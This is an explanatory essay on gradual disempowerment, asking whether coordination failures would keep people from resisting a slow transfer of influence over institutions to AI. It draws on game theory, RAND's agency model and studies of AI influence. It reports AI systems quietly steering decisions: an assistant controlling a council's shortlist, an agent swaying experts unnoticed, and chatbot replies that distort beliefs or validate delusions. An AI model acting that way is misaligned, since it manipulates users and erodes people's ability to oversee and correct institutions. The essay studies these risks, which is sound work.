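# Do Coordination Failures Prevent People from Resisting a Gradual Loss of Influence to Technology?

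## What is the claim about coordination failure and loss of influence?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps. The name comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that circulated in January 2025. In *Position*, the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast this process with the abrupt takeovers that writing on AI safety usually describes. They argue that it could happen without any machine rebelling or anyone planning it. A company, ministry or household hands a task to an AI system because the system does it better or more cheaply than a person, and those that refuse fall behind the others. Together, these choices could leave people unable to steer the institutions they live under, and the authors think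 the loss could become effectively irreversible.

The summary of *Position* raises the obvious objection that people would notice a gradual loss of influence and coordinate to stop it, and answers, "Not necessarily." Unlike a sudden takeover, a gradual one leaves years for correction, so anyone who fears it needs to explain why people would not use that time.

### The six claims

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a long commentary by a writer who follows AI closely, quotes the six claims on which the argument rests and thinks the case stronger than its authors make it. In brief:

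1. Large systems such as governments and markets broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate human action, and the systems' own need for human labour and thought.
3. As that need shrinks, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
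5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse.
6. If several go wrong together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme case the ability to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim's distinction between explicit and implicit influence. People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. They have implicit influence because institutions need their work, taxes and consent. For example, a coffee drinker who changes brands because of how a company pays its growers is using explicit influence. But the coffee trade also needs pickers, roasters, drivers and baristas. It has to offer them terms they will accept, and they spend their wages on things people want, including coffee. This implicit influence is unintended, and people have it even if they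 have never thought about where their coffee comes from. If machines take over the picking, roasting and serving, a boycott is still legal, but the people who would join it have less money to withhold and no longer have shifts they could refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has yet lived without it.

The sixth claim covers both relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. The relative case is harder to reason about, partly because losing influence while living comfortably gives people a weaker reason to resist than hunger does.

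The argument also needs a premise about resistance, which none of the six claims provides. A system that drifts can recover if people notice the drift and correct it, so permanent disempowerment follows only if they fail to notice or correct it.

### Why resistance might fail

Suppose voters use the law and public disapproval to slow the replacement of workers by technology. Companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to oppose both, and each round of replacement gives them more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they get the law weakened, their profits rise again. Kulveit and colleagues say such distortions reinforce each other, with economic power shaping culture and politics, and cultural changes altering how people vote and what they buy. People who defend their position in one system therefore find that the other systems they meant to use for that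 defense are under pressure too.

A remedy in one system can also shift the burden to another. For example, the authors propose a progressive tax on AI revenue, with the proceeds going to people. This could make up for lost wages, but households would then depend on the government's willingness to keep paying them rather than on an employer's need for their work. The authors expect a state funded by AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens, though Mowshowitz doubts that taxation matters so much here. The tax may still be a good idea, but it solves the economic problem only as long as the government remains accountable to voters, and it makes people rely more on that accountability just as the government's incentive to maintain it weakens.

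But the links between systems can carry corrections as well as damage. Critch and Russell, two Berkeley computer scientists whose own scenario appears below, give the example of lead in food. Small amounts do slow harm that no individual eater can perceive, yet states restrained the market by setting up regulators to test food. So we can't tell from interdependence alone whether systems will correct harm or spread it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that AI, unlike lead, would take over work inside the institutions that have to make the corrections.

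They add that AI could damage coordination directly. It may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which "might make coordination amongst humans more difficult." Of the reasons they offer, this one depends most on how people come to use AI systems that are still changing.

"Not necessarily" means only that successful coordination is not assured. That is hard to dispute, and it would justify some precaution by itself. Mowshowitz makes a much stronger claim. He regards disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if engineers succeed in making AI systems do what their users want, and he argues that if people cannot coordinate to pause the development of more capable AI, they have even less hope of limiting its use. A limit on use has to bind every firm, government and individual with something to gain from the technology, and he thinks it would require far more intrusive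 measures than a halt to development. This comparison doesn't establish how difficult either would be. A society might also restrict AI in some settings, such as courts or ministries, without restricting it everywhere.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to an earlier step in the argument. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen assumed that human owners would control every AI system, and that the systems would have to coordinate with one another to threaten humanity. Mowshowitz replies that many people will choose to let AI systems run autonomously because this is more efficient, and that the scenario involves no collusion among the systems. The disagreement matters for resistance because, if owners do keep control, some people keep a great deal of influence while others lose theirs, and people no longer share an interest in stopping the process.

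The idea predates its name. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described a world that slips from human control without any definite point at which people agree that it has happened. In that world, popular pushes for reform are badly aimed, and states that slow down fall behind the others. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade among themselves without human input and become harmful so gradually that collective action against them is hard to start.

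### What coordination involves

"Coordination failure" is a loose term for cases in which people would gain by acting together but do not, because they are tempted to leave the effort to others, are unsure what others will do, or have no means to organise.

In a collective-action problem, all members of a group would gain if all contributed, but each does better by not contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* takes its classic illustration from David Hume. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the project will fail without him. A thousand owners can hardly manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Suppose each of the thousand can pay £10, and each £10 improves the meadow by £50, shared equally among them. If everyone pays, each owner spends £10 and receives £50. But an owner's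 own £10 returns only 5p to that owner, whatever the others do, so each does better by withholding it. If all withhold, the meadow is not drained. Someone who enjoys the drained meadow without having paid is free riding.

The encyclopedia uses "collective action problem" for a wider range of conflicts than this. It reserves "coordination problem" for cases where people lack information but have no conflict of interest, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. Arguments about disempowerment use "coordination" for both, although better information solves only the second kind of problem.

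In an assurance problem, each person is willing to act if enough others do, but everyone holds back because they doubt the others will. The standard example is a hunt, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) traces to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but any one of them can leave to catch a passing hare, which is a small but certain meal. Unlike the meadow owner, the hunter doesn't want to leave the work to others. He prefers the deer and will stay if he trusts his companions to stay. If there are two hunters, a hare is worth 1, a share of the deer is worth 3, and a hunter left alone at his post gets nothing, then each does better by staying when he thinks the chance that his partner will stay is above one in three. Below that, he does better by chasing the hare, even though both would prefer to share the deer.

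Common knowledge would give the hunters confidence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses the example of a class whose instructor is running late. Every student may know this while believing that no one else does. Once a student announces it aloud, each student knows that the others know, and that the others know this about each other. The students learn nothing new about the instructor from the announcement, but they learn what the others know, and people need this when they are deciding whether to take a risk together.

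Leverage is how much a group can hurt others by withdrawing its work, money, votes or obedience. Cooks who walk out of a restaurant on a Saturday evening have plenty of it. If the owner has installed a machine that cooks as well as they do, the same walkout hurts him very little, even if the cooks are just as united.

Coordination capacity consists of the organisations, trust, shared facts, and freedom to communicate and assemble that a group needs to act together. Tenants who have an association, a meeting place and a record of past repairs can respond to a rent rise within days. Tenants in an identical block who have never spoken to one another may be just as angry and do nothing. Both groups might have equal leverage, because the landlord needs their rent, but only the first is organised enough to use it.

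### Five steps, and where they break

A city might hand its housing benefit decisions to an AI system until, in practice, no official can overrule a refusal. For residents to reverse this, five things would have to happen.

1. They notice that no person decides any longer.
2. They object to it.
3. They learn that others object too.
4. Enough of them act, by protesting, voting or refusing to cooperate.
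5. Their action has force, in that the city would rather give way than bear the cost.

Resistance can fail at any of these steps, but only some of those failures are coordination failures. The clear cases are the third and fourth steps, where residents object but each thinks he is alone, or each waits for the others to act. A resident who hasn't noticed anything lacks information, though residents who each saw one odd refusal and never compared notes also have a coordination problem. A resident who has noticed and likes the quicker decisions has no resistance to coordinate. If a large, united crowd fills the square and the city carries on as before, the crowd has coordinated but lacks leverage.

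To separate these, suppose that everyone who objects could act at the same moment, without personal risk and knowing that the others would act too. If the city would then back down, the problem was a lack of coordination. If it would not, the problem was something else, and there are three main candidates.

People may fail to resist because they lack leverage, as at the end of Critch and Russell's story. They realise "with collective certainty" that the automated companies are working against human well-being, so they have common knowledge of the danger, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Earlier in the story, the obstacle was the difficulty of starting collective action against a gradual change. A failure to coordinate can thus lead to a later lack of power, and someone who looks only at the end will miss the earlier failure. Mowshowitz expects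 the same sequence, in which the system needs people to do the work "for now" but will not need them later.

People may also have opposed interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on free riding describes climate change as a free rider problem between nations, which persist over time and all end up worse off than if all had limited their emissions. On the article's definition, it is not even a collective action problem between individuals, because people who are old and rich today lose nothing themselves when the harm falls on people who will be poor later. Automation could create a similar conflict, which better communication would reveal but not remove. A shareholder, or a pensioner who enjoys cheap services, may come out ahead for the rest of his life while a twenty-year-old loses her bargaining power for good.

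Finally, people may simply prefer the technology. In Critch and Russell's scenario, goods become cheaper, most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects even well-informed people to disagree about whether things are going well or badly, while many are growing richer. Some people who accept a loss of influence in exchange for such benefits may be misjudging the exchange, but others may understand it and think it fair. The second group's inaction would not be a coordination failure, because they don't want to resist.

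In practice the steps affect one another, which makes the diagnosis harder. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quotes Jay Chooi, who runs a company that measures what AI-driven robots can do, as saying that "a lot of people feel very powerless" because solving the problem takes a whole-of-society effort. They may feel this way because they doubt that others will join, which is an assurance problem, or because they expect that even a full turnout would achieve nothing, which is a belief about leverage. Either belief keeps people at home, so an observer can't tell from a low turnout which one is responsible. A small protest is also likely to fail, which then seems to confirm whichever belief kept people away.

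The evidence on resistance, from past fights over machines to recent campaigns over AI, therefore has to be sorted by step. Polls can show whether people notice a change and object to it. The third step requires a separate measure of what people believe about their neighbours' opinions. Membership, turnout and strike records show how many people acted. To judge the force of their action, we also need to know how much it harmed its target and what the target conceded.

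## Would people notice a gradual loss of influence?

Suppose the city's housing benefit system decides claims faster than the officials did and makes fewer mistakes. An official who checks every decision delays claims, so her manager asks her to check one in ten, and a year later only the appeals. Each change is easy to defend. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American think tank, says that each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but thousands or millions of them can leave no human really deciding anything. He thinks people might even feel relieved, because their choices would seem to be getting easier.

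Rising wealth can hide the change too. A claimant who gets her money in a day instead of six weeks has little reason to ask who approved it. Unless the system refused her claim, she would not discover that nobody can overrule it, and most claimants may never have a claim refused. People would experience relative disempowerment this way, and it would look like progress in figures for income or customer satisfaction.

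The institutions may look the same as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently disempower civilisation, points out that formal authority could outlast effective influence. It represents human agency at a given time as a number from 0, meaning no meaningful agency, to 1, meaning strong influence. To score well, people must be able in practice to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI through their institutions, but they don't have to supervise every action. A city with three officials who can do this would score higher than one with three hundred who only sign forms. But the number is conceptual shorthand, and an observer couldn't use it to tell whether a particular city is at 0.7 or 0.4.

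There are also reasons to expect people to notice. A trend that looks smooth across a country consists of sudden events for individuals, such as a translator losing her last client. Not everyone has to notice, either. Food regulators detect lead that consumers can't taste, and a few auditors, journalists or union officials could similarly detect a loss of influence if they had something to measure.

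### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, point out that no widely accepted measure of human agency exists, and they try to supply one. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal when it would lose that power if any member left. On a panel of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such trios.

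Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also distinguish three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions. If the panel shrinks from five officials to three because software now does most of the work, any two can decide, so a minimal coalition shrinks from three members to two.

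In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. Suppose the city gives the panel's five seats to AI systems one at a time. The ten possible trios then change as follows.

| Officials | AI systems | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

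At first, any of ten groups of three officials can win a vote. The first replacement removes six of those groups, although people still hold four of the five seats. After the second, the officials can win without an AI system's vote only if all three agree. After the third, they can't win without one at all, while the AI systems can decide alone. Someone who counted only seats would see the same small change each time.

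The third mechanism is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people can choose from. Boudreaux considers it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options the AI left out. Dourado's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, which discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, includes an example that shows how much power this can give. The three voters in the example could be councillors deciding what to do with an empty school.

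| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library | Housing | Sale |
| 2 | Housing | Sale | Library |
| 3 | Sale | Library | Housing |

The councillors prefer the library to housing, housing to a sale, and a sale to the library, each by two votes to one. The council's AI assistant prepares a shortlist of two. If it leaves out the sale, the council chooses the library. If it leaves out the library, the council chooses housing, and if it leaves out housing, the council sells the building. The assistant's shortlist therefore determines the outcome, even though the councillors vote freely and the winning option gets a majority.

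The assistant could do the same without leaving out any options. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option the assistant saves for last will win. This works only because the majority preferences form a cycle. Leaving options out is more powerful, since it can defeat even a unanimous preference. If all three councillors would like a clinic best, but the assistant never mentions it because it judges it impractical, they won't get one.

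An auditor who watched only the final vote would find that any two councillors could decide the outcome, as they could before the assistant was introduced. To detect whether the assistant was controlling the agenda, the auditor would need to know which options it had considered and rejected.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consists of one AI system, human votes no longer matter. But a jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and the jurors are not disempowered. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless it is also known who is in them. Even knowing the members doesn't show whether people get what they want, because an AI member that always votes as the officials would have voted counts the same as one that never does.

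Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might not be able to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The end state is a feature of the model, though, and we would need evidence to tell whether any real institution is moving towards it.

### Would the warning signs work?

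Boudreaux suggests looking for evidence in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He cares more about the trend than any single reading. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend tests of how new AI systems affect human decision-making, minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure, and checks on whether an organisation could still return decisions to people. The benefits office, for example, could switch its system off for a week to see whether staff can decide claims without it.

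The override rate is the easiest of these to collect but perhaps the hardest to interpret. If officials overrode 12% of the AI's recommendations in the first year and 3% in the third, they may have stopped judging the recommendations for themselves, or the recommendations may have improved. To tell which happened, we would need to know what the officials would have done if the AI had recommended something else.

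In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether a small group of experts would notice losing influence to an AI agent. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Herdagdelen was on its fellows programme. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, to analyse data with the agent and recommend a policy. The task included four analytical decisions and a final recommendation. For each, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this, and the agent made the best honest case for its side.

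The experts chose the option the agent favored in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favored in the analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the experts still rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

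Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the agent may simply have persuaded people. The sample was also small, at fifty participants. But the experts remembered most of their decisions accurately and left out where those decisions had come from. An auditor who interviewed them would have missed most of the agent's influence. An override log would have recorded a high rate of agreement, but not that many of the experts would have agreed with the opposite recommendation. An institution could measure this influence in the same way, by varying what its system recommends in cases where either answer is acceptable.

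### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Even a change that people notice can stop seeming worth mentioning. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019) studied how this happens with weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. According to UC Davis, where Moore works, the researchers sampled 2.18 billion tweets with known locations, posted between March 2014 and November 2016, to see which temperatures made people post about the weather. People often did so when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, as in a very warm March, but they commented less if the same weather came back year after year. The researchers concluded that people judge the weather against recent years rather than a longer historical period.

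A baseline that moves like this can hide a gradual change of any size. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.03°C a year, and people compare each year with the average of the previous five. The middle of those five years is three years back, so each new year seems 0.09°C warmer than normal. After fifty years the temperature has risen by 1.5°C, but the fiftieth year still seems only 0.09°C warmer than normal. In general, if something changes by r a year and people remember n years, the gap they perceive is r(n + 1)/2, however long the change has been going on. Moore and colleagues found much the same when they applied their estimated baseline to climate projections. Although the projected temperatures rose substantially, the departures from what people would consider normal were small, and not clearly distinguishable from zero, throughout the 21st century.

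The same arithmetic would apply to influence. If officials reconsider 40% of refusals and that share falls by two points a year, it reaches 10% in fifteen years, but someone with a five-year memory never sees a gap of more than six points.

Extreme temperatures kept making posts more negative even as people mentioned the weather less. The researchers take this as a sign that people had come to treat the extremes as normal without adapting to them. People who lose influence might likewise still dislike the loss but talk about it less, and each would then have a poor idea of how many others object.

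The comparison with the weather is loose, and a loss of influence could be easier or harder to notice than it suggests. Tweets show what people choose to mention, and someone who says nothing about a hot March may still know that it is hot. Long temperature records can correct a short memory of the weather, but there is no such record of human influence. Unlike a warmer March, though, handing a task to an AI system requires someone's decision, which leaves contracts, budgets and redundancy notices that others can count.

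How the count is presented may also matter. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact* (2025), Liu and colleagues compared two ways of showing the same slow change. As they explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, they gave more than 700 people a plot of either winter temperatures in a fictional town or whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The two sets of data had matched correlations, so neither showed a stronger trend. People who saw the yes-or-no data perceived a greater impact from climate change. Computer modelling and follow-up experiments with 398 participants suggested that this happens because yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden shifts. A lake that used to freeze in most winters and now rarely does seems to have changed at a particular time, even if the temperature rose steadily.

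The benefits office could publish either kind of figure. "Officials overturned 3% of refusals, down from 4%" is like the temperature plot, and "no official overturned a refusal this year" is like the lake that didn't freeze. But a yes-or-no figure would hide the loss if it showed only whether officials are allowed to overrule the system, because the answer could be yes every year even if nobody ever did. EHN's *New study finds simple visuals can cut through climate change apathy*, a summary of press coverage, says that simplified pictures may lose some of the data's complexity and quotes a warning that psychological effects can be fickle. The participants were also judging a town they had no stake in, so the experiment is better evidence about perception than about whether anyone would act.

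### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost agency in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers are at Anthropic, and one, Raymond Douglas, is also an author of *Position*. The study concerns something narrower than influence over institutions.

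They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might ask it to draft her public comment because she is short of time, and submit a draft that doesn't express what she thinks. Any of these would weaken her resistance to the development, and she might not know it. Taking advice doesn't count as disempowerment in itself, and neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once you have GPS.

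Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. An assistant that fails to correct a wrong statistic is a mild case of distorting beliefs, and one that confirms a delusion about a government plot is a severe case. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of human raters' ratings. This is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "mild" would be more than one step off only on the severe cases.

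Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have this potential. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about society and culture, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

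The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, for example that a user had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these as lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude, and someone who still holds a false belief doesn't know to report it.

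User ratings are the most direct evidence here of whether people notice. Among conversations that Claude's users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where the harm seemed to have happened, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average. Conversations with distorted actions or value judgments, in which users often expressed regret, scored far below average. So users objected to a loss they could recognise, but those who had adopted false beliefs apparently didn't recognise one.

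The ratings are limited evidence because they cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less flattering or less directive reply. Users had asked for validation, verdicts or instructions in most of these conversations, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose but stayed below 10%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was due in part to new models, a change in who left ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal troubles.

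Developers also cannot rely on user feedback to correct the problem. They often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the reply people would prefer from several options. On 360 artificial prompts written to provoke disempowering replies, using Anthropic's standard preference model to choose replies did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

None of this measures influence over institutions. A person could have accurate beliefs, act on her own values, and still have no means of changing how an automated ministry treats her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that work could link the two. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the AI distorts those teams' judgments but the teams still outcompete people working without it, important work could drift away from what people value while people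 still appear to be doing it. The experiment with the 50 experts shows how this could happen without the experts reporting it.

### What are worried people worried about?

People can be anxious about AI without having noticed any loss of influence. When a poll counts everyone who is worried about AI, the total may include people worried about their jobs, dangerous systems, their electricity bills, or their say in how the country is run. CBS News called gradual disempowerment the AI doom scenario "you've never heard of" in a headline, which suggests that its editors expected readers to have other dangers in mind.

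Why people worry matters because governments and companies could address most of these fears while people's influence kept falling. Generous payments would help people who fear for their income. Better testing would reassure people who fear accidents, but safer systems would also be easier for an office to trust with more decisions. Someone who worries about prices might welcome automation if it made things cheaper.

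But people can defend their influence without thinking of it as influence. Workers who fight to keep their jobs, whatever their motive, also keep their employer dependent on them. This dependence is the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode. If the employer offers money instead of work, however, a worker who wanted security can be satisfied with the money, even though she loses her leverage over the employer along with her job.

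Researchers could separate these motives with a survey that makes people choose. They might ask whether people would rather their city had a benefits office where AI decides in a day and no official can overrule it, or one where an official decides in six weeks. They might also ask workers whether they would still object to automation if they kept full pay for life. The answers would help distinguish people who have never considered the loss from people who have considered it and think the exchange is worthwhile. But the choices would be hypothetical, and someone who picks the slower office in a survey may feel differently when she needs the money for rent.

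## Why might people who agree still fail to act together?

Suppose the city's residents have noticed that no official can overrule the benefits system, and most of them object. They may still do nothing, either because they are free riding or because they face an assurance problem. Telling a resident that everyone else is coming to the protest could reveal which. A free rider will stay at home because the protest can succeed without her, while someone who only doubted that others would come will join them. Announcing a high expected turnout could therefore raise attendance if the problem is assurance but lower it if the problem is free riding, so organisers need to know which problem they face.

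### Why a large group can lose to one firm

The economist Mancur Olson made free riding central to the study of politics with *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually don't organise to pursue a shared interest, though it had seemed natural to assume they would. He thought they fail for the same reason that Hume's thousand owners don't drain their meadow.

Suppose a firm wants to make a change that would cost each of 10,000 residents £500. A resident who joins the campaign against it spends £20 in fees and time, and raises the campaign's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. The firm would gain £2,000,000 from the change, and it can cut the campaign's chance of success by five percentage points by spending £20,000 on lobbying or elections.

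| Who pays | Cost | Effect on the campaign's chance | Who benefits | Amount at stake | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resident | £20 | +0.01 points | That resident | £500 | £0.05 |
| One resident | £20 | +0.01 points | All 10,000 residents | £5,000,000 | £500 |
| The firm | £20,000 | −5 points | The firm | £2,000,000 | £100,000 |

The resident would get back only 5p from spending £20, so she doesn't spend it, even though it would be worth £500 to the residents as a whole. The firm spends £20,000 to get £100,000. Together the residents stand to lose two and a half times what the firm would gain, but only the firm has a reason to spend anything.

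The residents could cancel out the firm's five points for half what the firm paid, since it would take 500 new members at £20 each, or £10,000 in total. But almost all the benefit of each member's £20 goes to other people. If the same £5,000,000 loss fell on only ten residents, each would lose £500,000, and joining would return £50 for £20, so all ten would join.

American sugar policy concentrates gains among a few people and spreads losses across many. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann notes that the US quota on sugar imports created 2,261 jobs while reducing overall welfare by $1.162 billion, or more than $500,000 a job. She doubts that free riding is enough to explain this, and argues that some people who seem to be free riding haven't noticed the policy. Sugar growers know what their representatives have done about sugar and vote accordingly, while most shoppers don't know.

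Olson thought large groups could organise if they offered selective incentives, which are benefits only for members or penalties only for non-members. If a residents' association gives its members legal advice worth £25, it is worth paying £20 to join, and the association can campaign with the fees. People would join almost entirely for the advice, because the campaign itself still adds only 5p. They may care little about the campaign, and may leave if they can get the advice free elsewhere, for example from an AI system.

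In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered the pessimistic view with cases of communities that had worked out for themselves how to share pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture in summer than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that the users had helped to make, monitoring, and light penalties for first offences.

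Protecting human influence in general this way would be hard. The villagers knew who was entitled to use the pasture, and anyone could see an extra cow. Nobody could list everyone with an interest in keeping people in charge of institutions, and a resident who ignores the campaign breaks no rule that her neighbours could enforce. Ostrom's cases are a better guide to smaller groups. A professional body of benefits officers, for instance, could forbid its members to sign decisions they had not read, check a sample of files, and fine those who broke the rule.

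The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell objected to two of Olson's assumptions. One was that every contribution adds about as much as the last. The first members of a campaign may achieve little, but once they have an office and know some journalists, each newcomer may add more than the one before. A critical mass of early contributors can therefore make it worthwhile for others to join. The other assumption was that a larger group has to pay more for what it wants. A court case against the benefits system might cost £50,000 whether it protects ten claimants or ten thousand, and the larger group is more likely to include someone for whom winning is worth £50,000.

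In the example above, a newcomer with £500 at stake would have to raise the campaign's chance of success by four percentage points for joining to be worth £20. Acceleration is unlikely to give an ordinary resident that much effect. But a critical mass can consist of unusual people. A resident with more than £200,000 at stake, perhaps because her business depends on the outcome, would join even if she raised the chance by only 0.01 points, and so might someone who enjoys campaigning.

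Large groups have also had more success than Olson's argument would suggest. Gunnar Trumbull, who studies consumer politics, points out that retirees, patients and consumers have all won representation, although each group is large and scattered. He thinks the public finds their demands more legitimate than an industry's, which gives them an advantage once they mobilise. Free riding puts large groups at a disadvantage, but they can still win.

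### Waiting for others to go first

Now suppose that residents don't want to leave the work to others, but none of them wants to protest alone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Someone considering a riot is less likely to be arrested in a big crowd, and a teacher without tenure will want more colleagues to commit to a strike than a teacher with tenure will. Governments that censor or watch their citizens can raise everyone's threshold at once.

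The sociologist Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

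Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The riot has one participant instead of 100, although only one member of the crowd has changed. He expected newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a deranged troublemaker.

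The share of people acting at the next moment equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share acting now. If r(t) is the share acting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r(t)) = r(t). If 60% of a crowd is acting and exactly 60% have thresholds of 60% or less, everyone willing to join at that level has already joined.

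Crowds with a more ordinary mix of thresholds can be just as sensitive to small changes as the crowd missing a threshold of 1. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. His model predicts that about four people riot if the standard deviation is 12, but almost all 100 do if it is 13. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, so a poll that reported only averages couldn't be used to tell them apart.

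We therefore can't infer that residents are content because their town is quiet, or that they are unusually angry because they riot. The same caution applies to resistance to AI. If nobody protests against the benefits system, that is only weak evidence of the residents' opinions when each of them is watching to see what the others do.

Residents also learn about one another from what they say, and people don't always say what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one you hold privately, because your private one is socially unacceptable. When many people do this, it can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) mentions two historical examples. In the late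 Soviet Union, many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. In 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans favoured racial segregation.

For example, an official may be willing to criticise her ministry's AI system if she believes at least 30% of her colleagues share her doubts. 60% do, but only 10% admit it, so she keeps quiet. Her colleagues then take her silence as one more sign that people are happy with the system.

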